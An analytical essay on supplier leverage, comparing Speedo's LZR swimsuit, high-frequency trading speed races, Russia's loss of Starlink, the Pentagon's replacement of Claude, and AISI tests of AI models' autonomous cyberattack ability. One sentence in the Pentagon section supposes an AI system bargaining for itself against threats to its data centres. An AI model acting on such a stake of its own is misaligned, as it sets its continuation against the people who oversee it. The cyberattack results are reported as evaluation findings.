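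Speedo's leverage depended on the LZR's advantage over the best rival suit, which was probably smaller than its advantage over older suits. The American firm TYR had a new suit, the Tracer Rise, and Matt Grevers won two golds and a silver and set a world record in it. Suppose the LZR was 2 percent faster than an old suit but only 0.5 percent faster than the Tracer Rise. Against an equally good opponent wearing the LZR, a swimmer would win 4 times in 100 in the old suit and 33 times in 100 in the Tracer Rise. Losing access to the LZR would then lower that swimmer's expected winnings by 17 percent of the prize if the Tracer Rise was available, and by 46 percent if only the old suit was.

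### How many medals the suit won

Published counts of the Beijing medals differ slightly. *Swimming's Flip Turn* (Spurrell, 2026) cites Speedo for the claim that swimmers in the LZR won 94 percent of the golds and 89 percent of all medals, and set 23 of the 25 new world records. Time gives the same medal shares and attributes them to NASA. *Swimsuit claim sinks* (Tushnet, 2010) reports that a federal court put the shares at 91 and 86 percent. With 32 races in the pool, the difference is one gold (30 versus 29) and about three medals overall.

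A higher figure, 98 percent, seems to be a mistake. GBH's *That's No Swimsuit, That's a Racing System* (2012) gives it as the share of medal winners, well above the count Spurrell takes from Speedo. Betuel's *Olympics Flashbacks* gives it as the share of world records, but 23 out of 25 is 92 percent.

These figures don't measure how much the suit helped. If nine in ten finalists wore it, they would win about 90 percent of the medals even if it did nothing. Spurrell reports that swimmers in an earlier Speedo suit, the Fastskin, won 83 percent of the medals in Sydney in 2000. Yet Rushall (2008) reports in *2008 Bodysuits* that a study of that year's results found no general improvement from full-body suits.

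Rushall, a sports scientist at San Diego State University, was the most thorough critic of Speedo's LZR suit. He pointed out that Speedo already sponsored most of the world's top-ranked swimmers, so most new records would have come in Speedo suits anyway. Nobody had published an independent test of the LZR, and only one of five studies of earlier bodysuits had found that they made people faster. He also noted that the Australian Libby Trickett broke a world record in the LZR one day and lost her best event in it the next. Swimmers might also swim faster simply because they believed in the suit.

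Rushall wrote this a month before the Olympics. A later article on his site, whose title begins *USA Swimming Records Have Proceeded Consistently*, repeats the argument that suits have had no notable effect, but makes an exception for the suits of 2008 and 2009. *Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* (2026) lists other changes that coincided with the fast times of 2008, including better starting blocks and pools and more sophisticated race analysis.

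The best evidence that the suits mattered is the drop in world records after they were banned at the start of 2010. Swimmers broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships, but only two between the ban and December 2011, according to White (2011). The starting blocks and race analysis remained in use, so they don't explain the drop. However, this evidence covers all the polyurethane suits, and most of the 2009 records came after rivals had overtaken the LZR, so it doesn't show how far ahead Speedo was in Beijing.

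### What swimmers gave up to wear it

Many swimmers had contracts to wear other brands. Andy Long, Speedo's co-president, said that Japan, Russia, China and Italy had cut ties with their suppliers and let their swimmers choose (Fitzsimmons, 2008, *Speedo blooms in Beijing spotlight*). Japan's coach said that swimmers without Speedo's LZR would not be able to compete. Kosuke Kitajima won the 100-metre breaststroke in a Speedo suit with the consent of his sponsor, the Japanese firm Mizuno. Nike also let its swimmers wear the LZR, and left the market for competitive swimwear that September. South Africa's captain, Gerhard Zandberg, faced a fine from his sponsor and said that an Olympic gold was worth much more.

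A swimmer who accepted a fine to wear Speedo's LZR suit must have valued it at more than the fine. But the fine went to his old sponsor, and Speedo could get at most the price of a suit from him. The LZR may therefore have been worth much more to swimmers than Speedo earned by selling it to them.

Others did not switch. Schubert made his 2 percent claim to 25 members of the US team at a meet in Manchester, and also said that swimmers who didn't wear Speedo at the Olympic trials might end up watching the Games at home. By the trials, only one of the TYR swimmers who had heard him had moved to Speedo. She switched months later, after a poor race, and testified that his remark had nothing to do with it. Several swimmers qualified for the Olympics in TYR suits. This fits the guess that TYR's suit was nearly as good, though loyalty and sponsorship money could also explain why swimmers stayed with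 TYR.

In May 2008, TYR sued Schubert and USA Swimming, the sport's national governing body, accusing them of conspiring to steer swimmers to Speedo, which sponsored USA Swimming and paid Schubert. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit escalates swim fight* reported that TYR put the long-term damage to its brand at up to $500,000. TYR also sued Erik Vendt, a swimmer who had tried its Tracer Rise suit, apparently liked it, and told the company two weeks later that he would wear Speedo. Vendt countersued for breach of contract and slander, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swim Wars heat up* (2008).

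Judge James Selna ruled for Speedo in 2010. Swimming World's *TYR Does Not Dispute Civil Court's Dismissal of Lawsuit Against Speedo* reported that he found no evidence of a "significant and enduring adverse impact on competition". He had earlier allowed TYR's theory that a trusted governing body could unlawfully disparage a rival supplier. The theory matters because a supplier's leverage depends on how big an edge buyers think it has, and swimmers trust their coach more than an advertisement to judge that.

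### Why Speedo could not charge more

FINA, swimming's international governing body, required manufacturers to make their suits available to all swimmers, so Speedo could not sell the LZR exclusively to one finalist or threaten to withhold it from anyone. KPBS's *High-Tech Suit Earns Gold from Some Swimmers* (2008) quotes the former swimmer John Naber, who thought this promise of access reduced any unfairness. Rick Sharp, who helped design the suit, said it could win a race for an elite swimmer unless the person in the next lane was wearing it too.

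The rule's effect is easiest to see with two equal swimmers and a gold medal worth $1 million to each. If a swimmer with the suit beats one without it in 96 races out of 100, and Speedo can sell it exclusively to one of them, getting the suit instead of racing against it raises a swimmer's chance of winning from 4 to 96 percent. Speedo can then charge up to $920,000. If both can buy the suit for $550, both do, and each again has an even chance but is $550 poorer.

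Speedo's behaviour before the 2000 Sydney Olympics suggests that weaker rules would have let manufacturers reserve their best suits for a few swimmers. Spurrell writes that Speedo first gave customised versions of the Fastskin to a small group of swimmers whose teams it sponsored, and later offered everyone else only a generic version. USA Swimming at first banned the suit from its Olympic trials because not everybody could get one. Today's rules require that suits be widely available and forbid customisation, so a manufacturer can't comply by selling a worse version to the public.

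FINA's rule did not cap the price, and Speedo might have charged more than $550, but the market was small. TYR, in a statement in Swimming World, put the whole market for competitive swimwear and equipment at $200 million, and most of the customers were not Olympians. Famous swimmers were worth more to Speedo as advertising than as customers, so it kept paying them to wear its suits. Long said that Speedo would keep sponsoring swimmers because one day its suit might not be the best.

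Within a year, Arena's X-Glide and Adidas's Hydrofoil, both made entirely of polyurethane, were faster and more buoyant than Speedo's LZR. By the summer of 2009, 22 other manufacturers were competing, according to Open's *Swimwear That Beat Phelps*. Phelps, whose contract bound him to Speedo, wore the LZR at the world championships in Rome. In the 200-metre freestyle he lost by more than a second to Paul Biedermann, a German in an X-Glide who had finished fifth in Beijing and had since cut four seconds from his time. A year earlier, swimmers had paid fines to get out of contracts with other brands, but by Rome a Speedo contract had become a disadvantage.

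A few days before that race, FINA's member countries had voted 168 to 6 to limit how much of the body suits could cover and to allow only textiles. After losing, Phelps threatened to boycott the sport until the plastic suits were gone. Two days later, FINA moved the ban forward from May to January 2010. Performances declined worldwide for a time, according to *Factors contributing to high-performance competitive swimsuits* (2026). Speedo remained the largest brand, but Keith (2024), in *Speedo Tops Olympic Medal Haul*, reports that swimmers wearing its suits won 50.3 percent of the swimming medals in Paris.

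### Races of a few millionths of a second

In share trading, the contest is often a race to act on news that everyone can see. Suppose related prices move and raise a share's value from £10.00 to £10.10. A trader who had offered to sell at £10.00 must cancel the offer before somebody buys at the old price. The fastest firms try to buy first and gain 10 pence a share. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, the firm whose message arrives first gets the whole gain, however small its lead. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

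Ordinary market data record only successful trades and cancellations, so they don't show who lost a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used data that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain all 2.2 billion messages to and from the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

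The study found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races filled about 0.0001 percent of the trading day but accounted for about a fifth of trading in these shares. The margins were so small that in about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the edge of the exchange's network after the losing one but was processed faster inside it.

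The six most successful firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the losses. In the largest companies' shares, the top firm won 21 percent of races and lost another 18 percent, and the second won 18 percent and lost 27 percent. A tiny lead decides each race, but no firm in the top group has it reliably. Firms outside that group rarely win, and they often end up selling at an old price that the fast firms exploit.

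The figure of 5 to 10 microseconds doesn't measure the difference in speed between firms, because any definition based on nearly simultaneous messages will capture close finishes and miss cases in which one firm was so far ahead that nobody else tried. When Aquilina and colleagues allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the share of trading that took place in races doubled to 44 percent.

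The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second, but there were about 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from London, and their alternative definitions of a race gave worldwide totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

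Dividing the total prize into millions of small ones does not protect a slow firm. In the earlier roulette example, a player with slightly worse odds still won 47 of 100 prizes because luck decided most rounds. In high-speed trading, luck changes a firm's time by only a few microseconds, so a firm that is always a millisecond behind loses nearly every race and, over a year, nearly the whole prize.

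### A cable that was fast for two years

In high-speed trading, the sides in the contest are the trading firms, and suppliers sell them speed. The best-known supplier was Spread Networks. Futures on American share indexes trade in Chicago and the shares themselves in the New York area, so a firm that learns first of a price change in one place can profit in the other. Before 2010, the fastest cables between the two places ran along railway lines, and a signal's round trip took about 16 milliseconds. Spread spent about $300 million on a nearly straight route and cut the round trip to about 13 milliseconds.

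In *Flash Boys* (2014), the journalist Michael Lewis reports that Spread asked for about $300,000 a month, roughly ten times the price of the older lines. Spread offered the cable to many firms, so a customer could not expect to be faster than everyone else trading between the two cities. It was paying to avoid being 3 milliseconds slower than the firms that had the cable. A leader can thus help both sides and still collect from each, because each fears being the only one without that help.

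Spread's advantage lasted about two years. Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so a chain of microwave towers can be faster than a straight cable. By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to about 8.5 milliseconds. A firm that still relied on Spread was then 4.5 milliseconds behind, several hundred times the usual winning margin in London. The cable kept some value because microwave links carry less data and are less reliable in bad weather. In 2017 the telecoms company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for $127 million, less than half what the cable had cost to build.

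Being the fastest trader remained profitable even as different firms took the lead. In 2015, Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had shown that price gaps between Chicago futures and a matching New York fund lasted 97 milliseconds on average in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but that the profit on each contract stayed about the same. Competition shortened the gaps without making them less valuable, so firms had as much reason as before to pay for the next improvement in speed.

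### Making the race less steep

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the rules to use *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carries them out together at a single price. A lead of 5 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 20,000. In the example of the outdated £10.00 offer, several firms would have time to bid for the shares in the same batch. Their competition would push the price up towards £10.10, so most of the gain would go to the seller.

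Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, because those who quote prices now charge a little extra to cover what the fast firms take from them. They inferred this from the size of the profits, not from a market that had changed its rules. Regulators had not agreed on whether to act. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that the firms that profit from the races have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

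After FINA banned the plastic suits, swimmers went back to racing in suits that were much more alike. Batch auctions would still leave some trading firms faster than others, but being slightly faster would rarely decide who won. For a supplier like Spread, the result would be much the same as a ban. Its 3 milliseconds would have mattered in only about 3 percent of cases, so a trading firm would have had little reason to pay ten times the usual price for them.

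Speedo's lead was shorter than Spread's, but it coincided with the Olympics, which swimmers get to compete in only every four years. The LZR was the best suit, or close to it, during the week of Olympic swimming. By the following summer its lead was gone, and Speedo's most famous swimmer was losing in the LZR. Spread had to stay ahead every trading day because its customers could leave for a faster link as soon as their contracts allowed.

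Spread had a better bargaining position than Speedo while its lead lasted. It could choose its price and its customers, and trading firms had large, regular profits to pay from, whereas FINA required Speedo to serve every swimmer. FINA could make that rule, and later ban the suits, because swimmers who wanted to race at the Olympics had to accept its decisions. Two rival states that depend on the same supplier would have to agree on such a rule themselves, and each would have to be able to tell whether the other was following it.

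## What happened when Russian and US forces lost their preferred supplier?

No governing body like FINA can make a military supplier serve both sides of a war on equal terms. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, cut off Russian troops in Ukraine who had been using its Starlink internet service without permission, while continuing to serve the Ukrainians. A month later the US Defense Department ordered its staff to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic and the only one that had been available on the department's classified networks. Both groups had to replace a supplier that many of them would rather have kept.

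Losing a preferred supplier can hurt in two ways. The substitute may be worse, and even an equally good one may require people to retrain, rebuild their tools and get new equipment approved. Economists call this second loss a *switching cost*, and it mostly ends once the change is complete. The harm from a worse substitute lasts as long as the capability gap does.

A temporary loss matters more the sooner the contest ends. Suppose the outcome of a war depends on the average balance of strength over its whole length. A side that changes suppliers has a disadvantage of 2, on the scale of the earlier tables, for six months and none afterwards. In a one-year war between equals, the average disadvantage is 1, and the side's chance of winning falls from 50 to 27 percent. Over ten years, the average is 0.1, and the chance falls only to 47.5 percent. A supplier that takes six months to replace can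 therefore have a lot of leverage in a short war, even if its rivals are just as good.

### How Russian units lost Starlink

Starlink connects portable terminals to the internet through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Both armies used it to send live drone video to command posts, which directed artillery and attack drones. The Insider's *No connection* puts the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 200,000, only half of which came through official channels. Russian troops got theirs through third countries and used accounts in the names of front men. Reports of this go back to 2024. By late 2025 they were also fitting terminals to drones, which operators could steer in real time to targets far behind the front. Jamming had little effect on the connection.

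On 27 January 2026, a drone that Russian operators had reportedly steered through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine lost their signal above 90 kilometres an hour, a limit aimed at the drones. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of registered terminals and said that all others would lose service. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates the cutoff to 1 February, but *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates it to 5 February.

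Some Russian soldiers wanted Starlink back badly enough to pay Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and one Russian channel about drones said it knew of 200 successful registrations. According to Ukrainian officials, Russians also blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. Ukrainian volunteers posed as a service that could restore access and collected the details of 2,425 terminals, along with thousands of dollars in fees. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front. SpaceX never offered the Russian army a deal, so the case does not show what it could have charged.

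### Radios, cables and a dish that needs the internet

Some Russian units went back to radio. Most of their radios were civilian Chinese models that need repeaters to reach beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. Ukrainian soldiers told the BBC that Russian plans had become easier to follow. Other units laid fibre-optic cable or used field telephones. Some set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas on towers, which Ukrainian drones attacked.

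The closest substitute was satellite internet from Russia's own Yamal satellites, run by a subsidiary of the gas company Gazprom. They are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, so a video frame would take a quarter of a second to get from a drone to its operator, and a command would take as long to get back. In that half second, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 20 metres. The dishes are also too bulky to be much use to a small unit. In a review from a pro-war channel, quoted by The Insider, soldiers complained that they needed a code to aim the dish and needed the internet to get the code. They also said that the connection was only fast enough to send a message, 50 gigabytes of data cost 6,000 roubles, wind knocked the dish out of line, and the warm, conspicuous dish showed the enemy where people were.

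These substitutes reached the front quickly. On 9 February, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for the Yamal and Express satellite series. According to OSW, Russian forces also made more use of mesh networks, in which each device passes on signals from the others, to navigate drones. But only the upper levels of command now had full internet access. A Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that almost every Russian trench had previously shared one network, and that other troops would have to rely only on voice messages.

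Despite the alarm in Russian channels, analysts largely agreed that Russia's army could function without Starlink. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, predicted "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". She thought the army could manage without either Starlink or the messaging app Telegram because it still had its radio networks and fixed lines. The Insider agreed, but cited Ukrainian estimates that Russia might need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command.

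The Insider made one exception, for drones steered through Starlink. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes deep behind the front, had not posted one since the start of February. Russia had no quick replacement for Starlink. Its older Gonets satellites can carry only short text messages, and the army's battlefield network, Sozvezdie-M2, was still not fully working after years of tests and hundreds of billions of roubles in spending.

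### Two hundred square kilometres

On 8 and 9 February, Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of the Zaporizhzhia region. Using maps by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, The Insider calculated that they retook more than 200 square kilometres there and in neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk in less than a week. It was Ukraine's most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. A more conservative estimate was 49 square kilometres. A spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed reports of a major counter-offensive, saying his troops were clearing the "grey zone", the strip that neither army firmly holds. The two estimates may differ largely because they count such ground differently.

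NATO officials and independent analysts attributed Ukraine's advance to Russia's loss of Starlink, but Ukraine had also deployed additional forces for the attack, two brigades according to some sources (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026, *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war*). Russian units had lost Starlink along the whole front, yet in the same two weeks they advanced near Sloviansk, Lyman and Kostiantynivka and north of Pokrovsk. Ukraine gained ground mainly where it had added troops. The cut-off probably made the attack easier, but comparing these sectors would be misleading if the Russian units in the south had depended on Starlink more than the others.

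The drop in Russian assaults is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. A Ukrainian drone operator told the BBC that the Russians had lost half of their capacity to attack. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so the fighting fell from an unusual peak to a normal level. If OSW's date is right, the drop also began three days before most of the terminals stopped working.

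Russia's internet regulator may also have contributed by slowing down Telegram, which Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. But the slowdown began on 10 February, after the Ukrainian attack had started, and the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone. Some Ukrainian soldiers suggested that the weather and planned troop rotations had played a part, and one saw no change in the shelling.

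A soldier told the BBC that getting orders through even five or ten seconds faster than the enemy was "a total game-changer". He may well be right about a single encounter, where whoever spots the other first can strike first. Yet a delay that decides many small fights did not reverse the movement of the front, even though the two armies were close enough in strength that neither had broken through. An army's strength also depends on troops, artillery and drones that fly without Starlink, so even a large edge in communications is a much smaller edge for the whole army.

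### Russia's replacement by the autumn

Russia has since begun to build its own network in low orbit, called Rassvet. *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported in November that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russian forces were already using it. According to 24 Канал's *Росія вже використовує аналог Starlink для військових операцій в Україні*, Russia launched 32 satellites in two batches, in March and July, while Starlink has more than 10,000.

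So few satellites can provide a connection only when they pass overhead. A security expert in Kyiv estimated that Russia gets at least two good periods a day, each longer than an hour, and saw signs that Russian jet-powered drone strikes had become more accurate. Two such periods make up only about a tenth of the day, but a commander can choose when to launch a strike, so the network may be much more than a tenth as useful as full coverage for planned strikes. It is much less useful to a unit under attack that needs to reach its headquarters at once.

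Gutterman was more sceptical in September, warning in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* that faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals could leave Moscow waiting years for a real equivalent to Starlink. In *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying*, Kirichenko (2026) also called the network small and partly broken, but reported in October that Russia was using it to steer drones over the front.

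Russia thus replaced basic communications within weeks, but it took about eight months to steer drones, and then could do so only for part of the day. The position of the front line by the autumn is weak evidence of how much this delay harmed Russia, because months of reinforcements, weather and changes in other weapons had also shaped it.

### Ukraine's own interruption

Ukraine depends on Starlink more heavily than Russia did. The Insider describes it as the main communication and command tool for the whole Ukrainian army. On 14 October, Ukrainian soldiers began to report problems with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reported interruptions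 of 10 to 20 seconds, which forced crews to cancel some drone missions.

Nobody has admitted responsibility for the limits on Ukraine's Starlink access. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX imposed them without warning at the White House's request, while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that both Musk and the White House denied this, and that Ukraine's defence ministry said the system was working again the next morning. If the limits were meant as pressure, the aim was to change Ukraine's choice of targets. The Insider describes an earlier case, in autumn 2022, when Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counter-offensive in Kherson because, according to Reuters' sources, he feared that too much Ukrainian success would provoke a nuclear response.

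The measured damage in October was small. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent. The share that got through therefore rose from 23 to 26 percent, or by about an eighth, and a change in Russian tactics might cause a rise of that size. A day of partial restrictions is also weak evidence about a long and complete cut-off, which would force Ukraine to replace its main system of command.

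### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 worth up to $200 million. Claude became the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military. The two sides then disagreed over Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes".

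In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quoted an official as saying that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. "Just" probably meant "simply" rather than "slightly", since the official was explaining why replacement would be difficult. The biggest problem for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in government applications was that they were not yet on the classified networks and were available only for unclassified work. A few days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

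On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that the government usually reserves for foreign threats. The decision gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. It also suggests that the Pentagon thought it would lose a lot by accepting Anthropic's two limits. It would have lost more than those two uses of Claude, because it was also negotiating with three other AI companies, and one official acknowledged to Axios that the dispute was a useful way to set the tone for those talks.

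### What users missed

Two weeks after the designation, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report in which staff, former officials and contractors said they were reluctant to switch. Some of their complaints were about quality. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers missed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Most of the complaints would have applied even if the replacement had been just as good. New systems need certification before they can run on military networks, and one contractor thought this could take months. Joe Saunders, the head of a company that sells security software to the government, thought replacing an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff would have to rebuild their automated workflows and agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves). Palantir's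 Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, relied on prompts and workflows that people had written with Claude Code. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

Some staff queried large data sets by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel, instead of asking Claude. They could not use a nearly equal rival until it was approved, so in the earlier model's terms they had temporarily lost *D*, the leader's whole advantage over no AI, and not just *d*, its edge over the runner-up. Others delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of an agreement before the deadline. Claude remained in use in the war with Iran despite the ban.

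Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expected little trouble. In the spring he told a conference that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and that "the workflows are very similar", according to Perez. On 1 May the department signed agreements to bring technology from seven companies onto classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

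### How good the replacements were

In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Maven switched within half a year, which suggests that the estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic, at least for a project with this much political backing.

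Michael had reason to praise a change he had overseen. The comparison also favours the newcomers if the Pentagon was still running an older version of Claude after deciding to drop it. But the comparison still makes it unlikely that Claude had a large and lasting edge in this work. If it had, its former users would probably have kept complaining about the quality of the answers after their tools worked again.

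Another official in Vincent's article still preferred Claude, but for a reason that has little to do with the model. Using a personal subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, which could not yet run agents or connect to an inbox. The portal already offered Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that two more leading models joined it at the end of August. A wider choice of models does little to make up for those missing features.

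Removing the last of Claude took longer. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products but had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the system, so he had a commercial reason to say this.

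The government seemed to think Anthropic was hard to replace in one area, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On the day the Pentagon signed with the seven companies, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but he called its Mythos model, which is known for this ability, "a separate national security moment". Senior officials had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April to discuss the model, and President Trump had said the company was "shaping up". The government was willing to drop Claude for analysing intelligence, where it had alternatives, but it kept talking to Anthropic about a capability it might not find elsewhere.

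### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her, finding that they punished Anthropic for its refusal and its public criticism, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the other law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

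The blacklisting gave the Pentagon leverage that the earlier calculations leave out. An ordinary customer can only take its own business elsewhere, but the government could also threaten Anthropic's sales to others, since defence contractors had to certify that they no longer used its products. Judge Lin's ruling would limit this threat, but the appeals court's decision leaves much of it in place. An AI system that bargained for itself would face similar threats, such as losing the data centres it runs in.

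### Capability and switching costs

The Russian army's first days without Starlink were chaotic largely because it had to change quickly. Soldiers looked for old radios, paid swindlers to reconnect their terminals and waited for dishes to arrive. Rebuilding the chains of command was also a switching cost, and even a Russian equivalent of Starlink would have taken time to hand out. After the new equipment arrived, a real difference in capability remained. The Yamal dishes were still slow and hard to move, and operators still could not steer drones far behind the front. Practice could not overcome the geostationary satellites' distance from the ground.

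At the Pentagon, by contrast, certification, rebuilt workflows and the return to Excel caused most of the disruption users described, and the department had got through most of it by September. Some of the remaining preference for Claude may reflect a real edge, most plausibly in programming, but nobody has published a measurement of that edge for military work.

The Pentagon's experience is still weak evidence that a slightly worse AI would be good enough in a close contest, because its opponents were much weaker. In 2026 the United States used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in a war with Iran. In the example at the start of this section, a six-month changeover cut an evenly matched side's chance of winning a one-year war from 50 to 27 percent, but it would cut a 99.3 percent chance only to 98.2 percent. Sankar could therefore have truthfully reported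 no operational impact even if the change had been expensive and the new models noticeably worse.

The Pentagon also chose when to leave. It gave itself 180 days, kept using Claude during a war, and did not switch it off until other models were in place. The Russian army had a few days' warning at most, and its enemy had asked for the cut-off. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude on a day it chose in March, many more people would have gone back to Excel, and the next-best model would not have helped, however good it was, until someone certified it. The appeals court majority accepted a related argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. A supplier that can choose when to leave has leverage from switching costs even without an edge, but it loses most of that leverage once the customer has a second supplier running.

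## How big is the lead among today's AI systems, and what does it win?

Once a side has a working second supplier, the leader's remaining leverage comes from its edge in capability. Researchers usually measure that edge with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score models. In 2026, the gap between the same few leading models ranged from a tie to a factor of two, depending on the benchmark, and the lead often changed hands within months or even weeks. Direct contests between a better and a worse AI are much rarer. The best-documented one took place in Anthropic's office, and the people with the worse AI did not notice.

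### Two models that can hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which is about as close as public tests come to a contest between states. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations because it considered the model's cyberattack abilities too dangerous for wider release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. On AISI's expert-level tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both did far better than the previous models, GPT-5.4 (52.4 percent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6 percent).

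AISI also tests whole attacks. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

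Anthropic probably never lost its lead, although these results look as if it lost it and won it back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that some of the first tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version on 7 April. Many of the early benchmarks were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

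Those estimates are imprecise, and their 90 percent ranges overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts at a simulated attack is also a small sample. Even if the two models were equally good, one would beat the other by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

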